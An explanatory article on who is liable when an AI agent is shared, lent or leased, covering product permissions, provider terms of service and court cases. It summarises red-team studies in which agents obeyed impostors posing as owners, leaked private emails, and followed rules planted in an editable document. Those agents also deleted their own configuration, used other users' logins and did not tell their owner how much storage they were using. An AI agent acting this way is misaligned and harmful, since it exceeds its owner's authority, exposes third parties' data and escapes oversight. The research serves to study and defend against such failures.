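# Who answers for an AI agent that is lent, leased, or shared between users

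## What does it mean to lend, lease or share an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, to pursue a goal someone has set. Where a chatbot would draft a letter for a person to send, an agent with access to a mailbox sends it itself. Many people now use agents that somebody else set up, such as a colleague's agent, a supplier's, or one that takes requests from everyone in a team's chat channel. Sharing of this kind is an ordinary product feature, and OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that have it built in.

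When a shared agent harms an outsider, at least two people were involved in what it did, one who set it up and one who told it what to do. If they didn't agree in advance who would pay, the law gives them little guidance. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers legal responsibility for AI agents unsettled in the United States, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. Both sources discuss agents in general, but when an agent is shared, a court would also have to weigh a second person's part in the harm.

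### The agent and the people around it

No definition of "AI agent" is universally accepted. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for technology and media, instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user defines. An agent has a model that does the planning, written instructions, a memory, and tools, the connections through which it reads files, posts messages or pays bills. It usually also has controls, such as a requirement that a human approve certain actions.

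An agent's configuration is its standing instructions, tools, memory, permissions and approval settings, but not the task it is currently given. Its credentials are the logins, keys and account connections that let it act in other systems. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it works out its own steps. The owner largely sets both before a borrower uses the agent, though a loosely worded task can widen its autonomy a lot.

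The provider is the company that supplies the model or service the agent runs on. The owner is the person or organisation with administrative control, meaning the power to change the agent's settings, grant access and switch it off. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition in a study of what went wrong when twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and trying to break them. Ownership in this sense has little to do with property. A woman who subscribes to an agent service may have no property in the software, but she is still the agent's owner if she can change its settings.

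A borrower uses another person's agent with permission and without paying, while a lessee pays to use it for a time. The user is whoever gives the instruction in question, which could be an owner, a borrower, a lessee or a member of a team. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also counts software as a user, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. Liability must still be traced to a person or an organisation, because an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out.

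The word "agent" can mislead lawyers. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, after both have consented. Software cannot consent, so calling it an "agent" does not make its owner a principal. Courts may still borrow from the law of agency by asking what the human or company behind an AI agent authorised it to do.

Official lists of roles do not quite cover someone who sets up an agent for her own purposes and lets an acquaintance use it for his. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes three roles under the European Union's AI Act: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer, who uses the system. IMDA's list is longer, running from model developers through platform, system and tool providers to deployers and end users.

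### Four ways to share, and one way to give away

The crudest way to share an agent is to hand over the login. The borrower can then do everything the owner can, including running the agent, rewriting its instructions, connecting new accounts to it and perhaps changing the password and locking the owner out. The provider's records may show a single account holder, even if someone else was typing. Many providers forbid sharing logins. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, access to the configuration files is roughly equivalent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises treating anyone who can alter those files as a trusted operator.

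A more careful owner lets someone run the configured agent but not change it. Superhuman's *Share and publish your agent*, a help page from the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly, calls this "interact" access. The borrower's requests go through the accounts that the owner connected. Depending on which accounts those are, the borrower can ask the agent to read the owner's email, edit her documents or post under her name in Slack, a workplace chat service. The owner cannot limit this access to one Slack channel or one folder. She can instruct the agent to stay within certain limits, and it will usually comply, but Superhuman calls such an instruction "a guideline, not a boundary". The company advises owners to ask themselves, for each connected account, whether they would share their login.

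Sharing an agent does not always give the borrower its owner's access. Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* describes a shared agent that answers questions from a company's documents using the permissions of the person asking, so a borrower learns nothing from files he could not already open. He uses the owner's configuration with his own credentials. "Lending an agent" can therefore mean lending a configuration, credentials, or both. Much of the danger comes from lending credentials, because a badly instructed agent cannot send email without access to a mailbox.

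In a team channel there may be no individual lender. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent, built on the company's Claude models, that works in a shared Slack channel. Personal assistants usually act with the permissions of the person they assist. Anthropic found that this fails when three engineers and a product manager all direct one agent, because no one person's permissions are always the right ones. The agent also keeps working after the person who asked has logged off. An administrator therefore gives the agent its own accounts, and it posts and edits under its own name. By default, anyone in the channel can instruct it. A member without direct access to a code repository can have the agent read it, if the administrator has given the channel access. Members therefore share the agent's powers, which may exceed their own. The organisation is the owner, acting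 through its administrator, and each member is a user in turn. In private messages, the same agent uses the individual's own accounts and name.

Leasing an agent means hiring it out for a fee. Kurakundi and Ho's *AWS Partner Guide to AI Agents and Tools in AWS Marketplace* describes how sellers list agents on Amazon's online market for business software. The seller can keep the agent on its own machines and let customers reach it with an API key, a code that identifies the caller. Customers pay upfront, per use, or through a mixture of the two, for the right to give the agent tasks and receive the results. They may see very little of how the agent works. IMDA warns that agents supplied by outsiders can be hard to observe and control, including what they infer from a conversation and how they store the data.

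Giving someone a copy is different from all of these because the recipient ends up with his own agent. Superhuman lets an author publish an agent so that colleagues can make their own versions, which run on the colleagues' accounts and never touch the author's data. A colleague who makes a copy owns it and can edit it however he likes. The original author has no control over the copy, although any mistakes in the original carry over. A colleague can instead "install" the agent, which is a halfway case because he supplies the credentials but his version updates whenever the author updates the original, so she can still change what it does. On Amazon's market, a seller can package an agent to run inside the customer's own cloud network. This is close to a copy if the customer can really alter and stop the agent, and closer to a lease if it cannot.

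### Legal terms

Seven ideas recur in every discussion of who pays for harm.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Causing harm by failing to take reasonable care | A shopkeeper leaves oil on the floor all morning and a customer slips on it. |
| Strict liability | A duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness | In much of the United States, a firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's walls pays for them, however carefully it laid the charges. |
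| Vicarious liability | Liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employer's for an employee | A bakery pays for the shop window that its delivery man carelessly breaks on his round. |
| Joint and several liability | Each of several responsible parties owes the victim the whole sum, which the victim can collect only once | Two builders carelessly weaken a wall, it falls on a car, and the car's owner claims the full repair from the builder who has money. |
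| Recourse | The right of someone who has compensated a victim to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party | The builder who paid for the car recovers half from the other builder. |
| Default rule | The rule that applies unless the parties or a statute provide otherwise | Business partners in England who never agreed on a split share the profits equally. |
| Rebuttable presumption | A conclusion the court draws unless the party it burdens proves the contrary | A court takes a correctly addressed and posted letter as delivered unless the addressee proves that it never came. |

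Default rules and rebuttable presumptions are easy to confuse. A default rule applies when an agreement doesn't cover an issue, while a rebuttable presumption applies when there is doubt about what happened. Vicarious liability fits AI awkwardly because it normally requires a wrong by a person for whom someone else can be liable, and software does not commit wrongs in the legal sense.

### What "who answers" can mean

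Shapira and colleagues describe an incident in which a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message. After the researcher pressed it, the agent wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand, but the secret stayed in the mailbox on the email company's servers. The paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the researcher, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the developers of the framework that allowed unrestricted commands, or the provider of the model.

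"Who answers?" is difficult partly because it combines three questions: who compensates the victim, who bears the cost in the end, and who must supervise. Suppose a stage light falls on someone in the audience at a concert. She claims against the concert hall, because she can find it and it has insurance. The hall pays her and then recovers the money from the firm that hung the light. Safety rules, meanwhile, may have required the hall's technical manager to inspect the rig that afternoon.

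The three are just as easy to separate when an agent is shared. An owner and a borrower can agree that the borrower will cover any loss. That settles who bears the cost between them, but not whom an injured stranger may sue, since the stranger signed nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit make the same point about contracts between businesses and AI vendors, which do not bind consumers or regulators. When IMDA writes that the organisations deploying agents, and the humans overseeing them, remain accountable, it is mostly concerned with supervision, such as setting limits, approving risky actions and auditing the people who approve them. These duties do not determine who owes money or how much.

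Someone who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise it. But an insurer can pay without supervising the agent, and a borrower may be the only person using it yet have too little money to compensate anyone. A rule that works well for one of the three questions can therefore work poorly for another.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

Ana owns a bookkeeping agent and has allowed it to send email without asking for approval. She lends it for free to Ben, who tells it to collect his overdue invoices. The agent writes to the clients of a third person, Carla, and falsely tells them that she is insolvent. One client withdraws, and Carla loses a contract worth 10,000. Ana and Ben never discussed who would pay if something went wrong.

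Ana's setting exists in real products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent asks before it writes or sends anything, unless its builder switches that to "Never ask" where the connected app allows it. IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data among the irreversible actions for which an organisation should consider requiring human approval. Agents have also sent damaging messages about people. Shapira and colleagues had a researcher impersonate an agent's owner and falsely report that a named man was threatening violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on. In that case, the person giving the instruction supplied the falsehood and told the agent to spread it, whereas Ben asked only for his money.

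Ana switched off the approval step that might have stopped the message, but she didn't know about Ben's invoices. Ben set the agent to work on his own business with a configuration he had not chosen. The provider supplied the model that produced the sentence about Carla. Carla, who is 10,000 short, had no dealings with the agent.

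## Who can change what a shared agent does?

Ana, Ben and the provider each controlled a different part of the agent that harmed Carla. A court or an insurer dividing responsibility among them would want to know which parts each could change and who would have noticed the changes.

The parts form layers, which people set in roughly this order. The provider trains the model. Somebody then writes standing instructions, connects tools, supplies credentials and chooses approval settings, usually before lending the agent to anyone. Memory builds up as people use the agent, and the current instruction comes last. Workspace agents, which teams build and share inside a company's ChatGPT account, are a useful example because OpenAI documents who can do what at almost every layer.

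### Owners, editors and people who can only chat

A person with "Can chat" access can give a workspace agent tasks and read its configuration, including its instructions and tools, but can't change them. A person with "Can edit" access can also change the shared draft and publish new versions. Only the owner can decide who may edit, set how widely the agent is available in the company, and delete it. Editors can invite other people to chat, so chat access can spread without the owner's approval.

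In a company, the owner rarely has sole control of an agent. Workspace administrators decide who may build and publish agents and which apps the agents can reach, and OpenAI lets them suspend other people's agents. They also manage the groups that owners can share agents with. If Ana shares her agent with a group called Support, anyone an administrator later adds to the group also gets access, and Ana might not be told. Someone who has been given access in several ways keeps the highest level, so removing them from one group may not change their access.

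In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, co-authors can edit, share and publish an agent but can't delete it, according to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*. They can also remove other people's access, except the owner's.

### What each layer allows

The table combines information from OpenAI's help page and its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a guide for customers' security and legal staff. "Builders" are the owner and the editors.

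| Layer | Who can alter it | Who can see that it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The provider; builders can only pick a different model | The provider |
| Standing instructions | Builders | Builders, in the version history; administrators, in audit logs; chat users can read the current text |
| Tools | Builders, within administrators' limits; some tools only the owner | Builders and administrators; chat users can see the current tools |
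| Credentials | Mainly the owner, for shared accounts; each user, for his own account | Administrators, in logs of app connections |
| Approval settings | Builders, where the app allows it | Administrators, in audit logs |
| Memory | Anyone who uses the agent, by using it | Administrators, in logs of what the agent stored, read and deleted |
| Instruction of the moment | The user, or whoever set up a schedule or program that starts the agent | The user, the Slack channel if there is one, and administrators |

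Nobody outside the provider can retrain the model behind a workspace agent, and outsiders may mistake a provider's choices for faults. Shapira and colleagues describe an example involving Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked an agent running on it about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with an "unknown error", as did the reply to a question about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attributed the interruptions to the provider's service, but the error message didn't include a reason.

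Changes to standing instructions are easier to trace. A workspace agent's builders can review and republish earlier versions, and a borrower can read the current instructions before relying on them. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Shapira and colleagues used, keeps its instructions in text files that the agent itself can edit. Anyone who gets such an agent to edit those files has changed instructions that the owner should control.

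A builder can choose which apps to connect and also constrain how the agent uses them. For example, she can let it send email only to addresses at one company. If Ana had limited her agent to addresses at the firms that owed Ben money, it could not have written to Carla's clients. Constraints limit what the agent asks an app to do, but not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but the agent may still receive an email containing that word through a different search.

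Default approval settings differ a great deal between products. A workspace agent asks before it sends anything, while OpenClaw's default, meant for a single trusted operator, lets the agent run commands on its owner's machine without asking. Two owners who keep the defaults could therefore lend out agents that differ greatly in how much they do without asking. The provider may also control some of the approval process. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer one alternative to constant permission requests, automatic checks by AI, and that users cannot always control those checks.

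A workspace agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one for each channel in Slack, where what one member tells it may affect how it treats the next. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, since the agent improves as the team corrects it in conversation. Shared memory also lets a user with no right to edit the agent change its later behaviour.

An instruction can also stay in effect after someone gives it. Builders can put a workspace agent on a schedule or let another program start it, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. The person who lent the agent may know the least about what it has been told to do, and she can hardly supervise instructions she cannot read. OpenAI's analytics page shows builders how many times the agent ran and how many people used it. In Copilot Studio, only administrators can read conversation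 transcripts by default, and a maker needs an extra role to read them.

### Whose account the agent uses

For each connected app, the builder of a workspace agent chooses between two kinds of account. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared connection, so nobody signs in during the run. Despite the name, this account may be the builder's own. OpenAI recommends using a service account, which is set up for software and not tied to any individual, and giving it access only to what the agent needs. It warns that if the builder connects a personal account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator".

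Builders must use a shared connection for every app that an agent uses in Slack because, as OpenAI explains, Slack cannot pause a run while each person who calls on the agent signs in. OpenAI's *Deploy ChatGPT workspace agents to Slack* lists the steps that administrators must take in both ChatGPT and Slack before anyone can place an agent in a channel. Administrators also decide which staff may publish agents with shared connections.

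Copilot Studio offers the same two options and allows both by default. If the maker of an agent connects a tool with her own credentials, the agent uses them for every user, so a colleague may be able to do things that only her account permits. Microsoft now lets administrators block maker-provided credentials for every agent in a chosen environment, a section of a company's Microsoft system with its own settings. The block takes effect almost immediately. Each user must then sign in, and the agent can do no more than that user could. But agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to sign in, so a company that relies on overnight agents has a reason to keep shared credentials despite the risk.

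The choice of account also determines whose name outsiders see. If Ana had connected her own mailbox, Carla's clients would have received a message from Ana, and Ana's email provider would have a record that her account sent it. The message might contain nothing that pointed to Ben. If Ben had connected his mailbox instead, the same message would have gone out under his name, even though Ana wrote the standing instructions and turned off the approval step. With a service account, the clients might see only the name of a company or a bot. The sender's name shows whose credentials the agent used, and under a shared connection that person may not have given the order.

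In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated world of shops, mailboxes and payment apps. One agent, asked by a user to buy earbuds, found another user's login in its memory, ignored a label identifying its owner, and paid with that person's saved card. To the shop, the cardholder appeared to have made the purchase. It also passed all nine automatic tests of whether the agent had done its job.

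Inside the company, logs can help connect an act to the person behind it. OpenAI says its logs for workspace agents record changes to the agent, the start and end of each run, messages the agent wrote, calls to connected apps, how the agent signed in to them, and each time it read, wrote or deleted a memory. Administrators can also retrieve the full configuration of every agent and a trace of every run. The log files cannot be altered, and nearly all events appear in them within half an hour. OpenAI describes this service as being for Enterprise and Edu customers, so a small business that lends an agent to a friend may have far fewer records. Carla cannot look at the logs herself, and how a court would treat them is a separate question.

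### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Access levels describe what the software permits, but people can also get an agent to do things by asking. In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues studied what someone could get an agent to do with little more than the ability to message it. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them email and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong and five cases in which the attempts failed.

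The agents carried out most requests from non-owners if the requests did not look harmful. They listed, created and transferred files for researchers their owners had never mentioned. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and bank details. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents have no reliable way to tell whom they serve, and tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent or spoke last.

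An agent could also mistake a stranger for its owner. When a researcher took on the owner's name in an existing conversation with the agent, it noticed that the account was different and refused. In a new private conversation, it had no record of this and accepted the claim. It then deleted the files that held its memory and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. A single conversation had given a stranger control of nearly all the other layers.

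In the memory case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an outside document that the researcher could still edit, and the researcher later added harmful ones. The agent followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and shared the document with another agent although nobody had asked it to. The owner had changed nothing, and anyone inspecting the agent's memory might have found the same link as before, because only the outside document had changed.

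Owners still had some control. In one case, a researcher pressed an agent for over an hour to leave the server, and it agreed. Its owner then told the agent that the server belonged to it and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and it stayed. This worked because the owner was there to see what was happening. In another case, two agents kept ever-larger files of their conversations with a researcher, at the researcher's request, and did not tell their owner how much storage they were using.

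The study shows that these failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do. Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to pass as an owner before one succeeded. The agents also rejected more than a dozen variations of disguised instructions, and refused to forge an email's sender or tamper with stored messages.

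The settings were also unusually permissive, giving the agents unrestricted command of their machines, no limits on their tools, and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw does not support sharing one agent among people who distrust each other. Under its guidance, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and users who may be hostile need separate installations. An owner who ignored this advice would be in a weaker position than one who followed it.

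Both models date from early 2026 or before. The email disclosures, the impostor and the planted rules all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, although the Claude agents also handled files for strangers. This difference is weak evidence about the models because there were six agents and no common set of tests.

### Newer models with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with simulated colleagues of different ranks, including some models released after *Agents of Chaos*. In one test, the model had to choose which of its colleagues' conflicting orders to follow. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both obeying the wrong orders and refusing the right ones. Carrying out the chosen orders was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when colleagues' requests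 were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

Guarding confidential information got harder as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, with a score of 99.9, but scored only 60.4 for helping the people who were entitled to the information. These results are clearly better than a reader of *Agents of Chaos* might expect. However, Yang and colleagues labelled each message with its sender, so the models did not have to work out who was writing, which the agent in the impostor case failed to do. The scores therefore offer little assurance to an owner whose product does not verify senders.

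Stored credentials seem to be a danger mainly when another person's login is presented as the user's own. So and colleagues filled a shared memory with 763 logins from 99 simulated users. Memory searches returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents given these retrieved notes used such a login in at most 3 of 60 runs with the ordinary forms of note. In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, worded as if it belonged to the user. All seven models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs.

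Naming the login's owner in the note made most of the difference. In matched pairs of runs with another form of note, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1 when the note included the owner's name. When the note named the wrong person, much of the misuse came back. So and colleagues designed this as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The results suggest that whoever designs the memory, often the provider, can prevent a good deal of harm with little effort. Ana and Ben may have no say in how their agent labels its notes.

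An agent's memory can misstate permissions even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports simulated purchasing tasks in which 25.9% of an agent's memories recorded authority that nobody had given, and the agent took unauthorised actions at a rate of 26.6%. Some memories changed a permission, and others kept an old one in effect. The researchers replaced the false memories with accurate ones, repeated the requests, and confirmed that the false memories had caused the unauthorised actions. A better-behaved model would not necessarily prevent this, because the model was acting correctly on what its memory contained.

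Ordinary preferences spread from user to user as well. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions from hospital databases. One user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent stores the explanation. A later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong count and no warning. Across two hospital databases and a Slack workspace, such harmless habits changed a later user's result in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers paired each habit with later tasks that it might spoil, and they used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of how today's products behave.

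Cleaning up what the agent stored cut the rate of the problem from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in one hospital database, where the memory also contained program code. Labeling preferences by user is also only a partial fix. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents applied other users' preferences even when labels showed whose they were.

For a lent agent, this could add a fourth person to the dispute. Suppose an earlier borrower had told Ana's agent to describe slow payers as insolvent, and the agent had kept that instruction in its memory. Ben's ordinary request could then have produced a message like the one about Carla, although neither he nor Ana had asked the agent to call anyone insolvent. Unless the agent's memory recorded who gave the instruction, they might never find out that the earlier borrower was involved.

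## What do account terms say about letting someone else use your agent?

Ana and Ben made no agreement about the loan, but Ana had already accepted her provider's terms of service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict lending an account and make the account holder responsible for what happens under it. Such terms settle many questions of responsibility between Ana and her provider, fewer between Ana and Ben, and very few for Carla.

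### The clauses

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, a customer may not share her login or make her account "available to anyone else". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also ban both, along with sharing an API key. Both companies hold the customer responsible for all activity under the account, with no exception for activity she knew nothing about.

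Business customers have more freedom to give others access. OpenAI lets a company give each staff member an account, but only one person may use each account, and OpenAI holds the company responsible for everything its users do. The company may not resell or lease access to its account, though it may build a product on OpenAI's models and offer it to customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version for US government buyers, also let a company build products for its own users, but the company needs Anthropic's approval to resell the service itself.

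| Terms and effective date | Sharing a login | Reselling or leasing | Activity under the account | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals, 1 January 2026 | Banned | Banned | Customer responsible for all of it | Customer responsible |
| OpenAI, businesses, 1 January 2026 | Banned; one person per user account | Banned for accounts; products built on the models allowed | Company responsible, including for users of its products | Company responsible |
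| Anthropic, individuals, 8 October 2025 | Banned | Reselling banned | Customer responsible for all of it | Customer responsible for all "Actions" |
| Anthropic, businesses, 17 June 2025 | Not among the listed restrictions | Reselling only with approval; products built on the models allowed | Company responsible for all of it | No separate clause; company decides when a human should review outputs |

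The effective dates of the two business agreements come from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The OpenAI wording is from a May 2025 version, and OpenAI (2026) kept the same bans in the edition for US government buyers approved in April 2026. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, similarly bars its customers from letting any user share an account with another person, according to ConductAtlas.

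OpenAI's newest clause, on agents' actions, is in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. These terms supplement both the consumer and the business agreement and override them in a conflict. The clause covers "dots", which ConductAtlas describes as autonomous agents, and related features. The customer is responsible for what these agents do and share on her behalf. She must supervise them as closely as the task and its possible consequences require, which includes setting limits and reviewing their actions and messages. If an agent buys something for her, she is responsible for the transaction and must monitor her accounts for errors.

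OpenAI wrote this clause as if one person chose the agent's access, authority and instructions, but when an agent is lent, two people make those choices. Ana's agent collected debts on Ben's behalf, which suggests that Ben is responsible, but if he was working in Ana's account, the account clause suggests that she is. It is just as hard to say who must review the agent's messages, since Ana may be unable to read them and Ben may not know that she switched off the approval step.

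OpenAI comes closer to dividing responsibility in its rules for GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share. Between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is solely responsible for the configuration and any output based on it. OpenAI advises everyone else to use only GPTs they "know and trust". If Ana's agent were a GPT, she would answer to OpenAI for the configuration, while Ben would still be responsible for activity under his own account. A false sentence about Carla could fall under both clauses, but neither divides responsibility for it between Ana and Ben.

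If Ana and Ben were colleagues using their employer's workspace, neither would owe OpenAI anything under the business agreement, because their employer is the customer. Whether the employer could recover money from either of them would depend on employment law and its own policies.

### A ban on sharing accounts, and products made for sharing agents

Colleagues can still share an agent under these bans, which is a selling point of some products, as long as each person signs in with their own account. A builder can give a colleague "Can chat" access to a workspace agent without sharing her login. If she gives him her password instead, she breaks OpenAI's rules, even if he asks the agent the same question.

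The line between permitted agent sharing and banned password sharing does not match the risk very closely. OpenAI's business rules let a colleague with his own login use an agent that sends mail through a shared connection, which may be the builder's own mailbox. He could do far more harm that way than by borrowing the builder's password to an account with no connected apps. The ban does keep the records usable, because each login then corresponds to one person. That may be its most useful effect in a dispute about who gave an instruction.

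Account terms are less clear about agents that people run on their own machines. Suppose Ana runs OpenClaw with an API key and lets Ben message it in a group chat. Ben never sees the key, but every request he makes goes through her account. API keys fall under Anthropic's commercial terms rather than its consumer terms, and Anthropic allows customers to use its models in products for their own "customers and end users". Ben might count as an end user of a very small product, or Ana might just be passing on access to the service. Anthropic's general wording doesn't specifically address favours between friends, and it supports either reading.

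OpenAI's terms don't allow someone to rent out a personal ChatGPT account, but they do allow her to build a product on OpenAI's models and charge for it. She is then responsible to OpenAI for what the product's users do. If she wants to pass that responsibility on to her customers, she has to write it into her own contract with them.

Business terms also cover how a company supervises its users. OpenAI makes the company responsible for getting any consent it needs before its administrators read users' content and logs. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a company on a team or enterprise plan must tell its users that it can access and control the data they submit. When an individual lends an agent to a friend, there is no obvious point at which she would tell him that she may read his requests.

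### What a provider can do with these clauses

The clauses matter most when something has gone wrong. Both companies can suspend or close a customer's account, and can cite the responsibility clause if the customer blames them for what a borrower did.

Anthropic goes further and requires every consumer to indemnify it, that is, to cover its losses from claims connected with their use of the service or with the agent's actions. If Carla sued Anthropic and won, Anthropic could try to recover the money from Ana, its customer. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations, so whether Ana would have to indemnify OpenAI might depend on whether she keeps books for a living.

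The terms also limit what a user can recover from the company. For an individual, OpenAI's limit is the fees paid over twelve months or $100, and Anthropic's is the fees paid over six months or $100, whichever is greater in each case. If Ana paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if she had paid Carla the full 10,000. She might get less, because OpenAI also excludes lost profits and Anthropic excludes damages of every kind, as far as the law allows.

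Both providers give paying business customers slightly more protection by promising to cover certain claims against them, but only claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. A claim over a false statement that a firm is insolvent would not qualify. OpenAI also withdraws its promise for output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. No comparable condition deals with approval settings and harm to people like Carla, but OpenAI's condition shows that a provider is willing to make its protection depend on how the customer configured the product.

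None of this binds Carla, who accepted no terms. If the law gives her a claim against the provider, the cap in Ana's contract does not reduce it, and Ana's promise to be responsible for her account does not defeat any claim Carla has against Ben. Ana's indemnity could still affect who ultimately pays, since a provider that had paid Carla might then seek reimbursement from Ana. Ana is an individual who could not have retrained the model, and she may have much less money than the provider.

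Consumer law also limits these clauses. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* keep the account clause word for word but leave statutory consumer rights intact, apply the law of the customer's home country, and let her sue in her local courts. OpenAI also promises to provide the service with reasonable skill and care. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. A court might therefore refuse to apply the account clause to someone who was hacked despite guarding her password well, but it has less reason to help a customer who knowingly gave the password away.

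These protections can be lost when the use is commercial, because OpenAI's European terms then restore the liability cap, the indemnity and California law. Ben was chasing invoices for his business. If OpenAI could treat his use of Ana's account as hers, Ana might lose some of her consumer protection by helping a friend. The terms don't settle whether OpenAI could do that.

### Does the law treat what happens under an account as the holder's own act?

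Carla might still argue that Ana is bound by the account clause, in which she promised to be responsible for everything done under her account. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected an argument of this kind in a 2011 case about eBay (VIII ZR 289/09).

Someone used a woman's password-protected eBay account to auction a complete set of bar and restaurant equipment, starting at one euro. A buyer bid up to 1,000 euros, but the offer was withdrawn the next day while he was the highest bidder. He valued the equipment at 33,820 euros and sued the account holder for the difference, 32,820 euros. She argued that her husband had posted the offer without her knowledge.

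The court held that the offer did not bind her unless she had authorised it, approved it afterwards, or created the appearance that her husband could act for her. Storing her password carelessly was not enough. eBay's terms made members generally liable for all activity under their accounts, but the court held that the buyer could not rely on them because they governed only the relationship between eBay and each member. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are very similar, so a German court would probably treat them the same way.

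Two years earlier, the same court had been much stricter with an account holder (I ZR 114/06). A man's wife had used his eBay account to advertise a necklace with the name Cartier, and companies in the Cartier group sued him for infringing their rights. He had left the login details within her reach, and said he knew nothing about the advertisement. The court held that a holder who fails to secure his login must accept being treated as if he had acted himself, because he creates a risk that nobody can tell who was behind the account and so whom to hold responsible. It sent the case back to the lower court for further findings.

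The rulings differ because they involve different kinds of claims. A contract requires agreement, and the woman in the equipment case had agreed to nothing. An infringement harms someone who never chose to deal with the account and who needs to know whom to pursue. Carla's position is closer to Cartier's than to the disappointed bidder's, because her loss comes from a false statement, not a broken agreement.

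The analogy is limited, though, because the 2009 ruling depended on an eBay login identifying one member to everyone else on the site. The court has declined to extend the ruling to internet subscribers accused of others' infringements. Outsiders see the mailbox an agent writes from, not the provider account behind it, so the reasoning fits Ana fairly well if the mailbox was hers and poorly if it was Ben's.

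Ana let Ben in deliberately, which neither account holder claimed to have done. That makes it easier to say she accepted a risk, but it does not mean she authorised a lie about Carla. Her permission could matter more in a contract dispute. If Ben had the agent order supplies in Ana's name every month and she let it continue, a supplier could argue that she had created an appearance of authority. German courts usually look for conduct that is repeated or lasts for some time before accepting this argument, so it would be harder to hold her responsible for a single odd order.

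### Cards and codes handed to someone else

American payment law has a much simpler rule for lending. Regulation E, the federal regulation on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, protects a consumer against unauthorised transfers, but its definition of these, in 12 CFR 1005.2(m), excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave her debit card or code herself. She is liable for those transfers until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. If she loses the card instead and reports it within two business days of finding out, she is normally liable for at most $50.

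The official commentary says a consumer is fully liable to the bank for transfers even when the person she authorized, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave. If Ana gives Ben her debit card and PIN to buy stamps and he buys a television, the bank does not have to refund her, but she can still claim the money from Ben.

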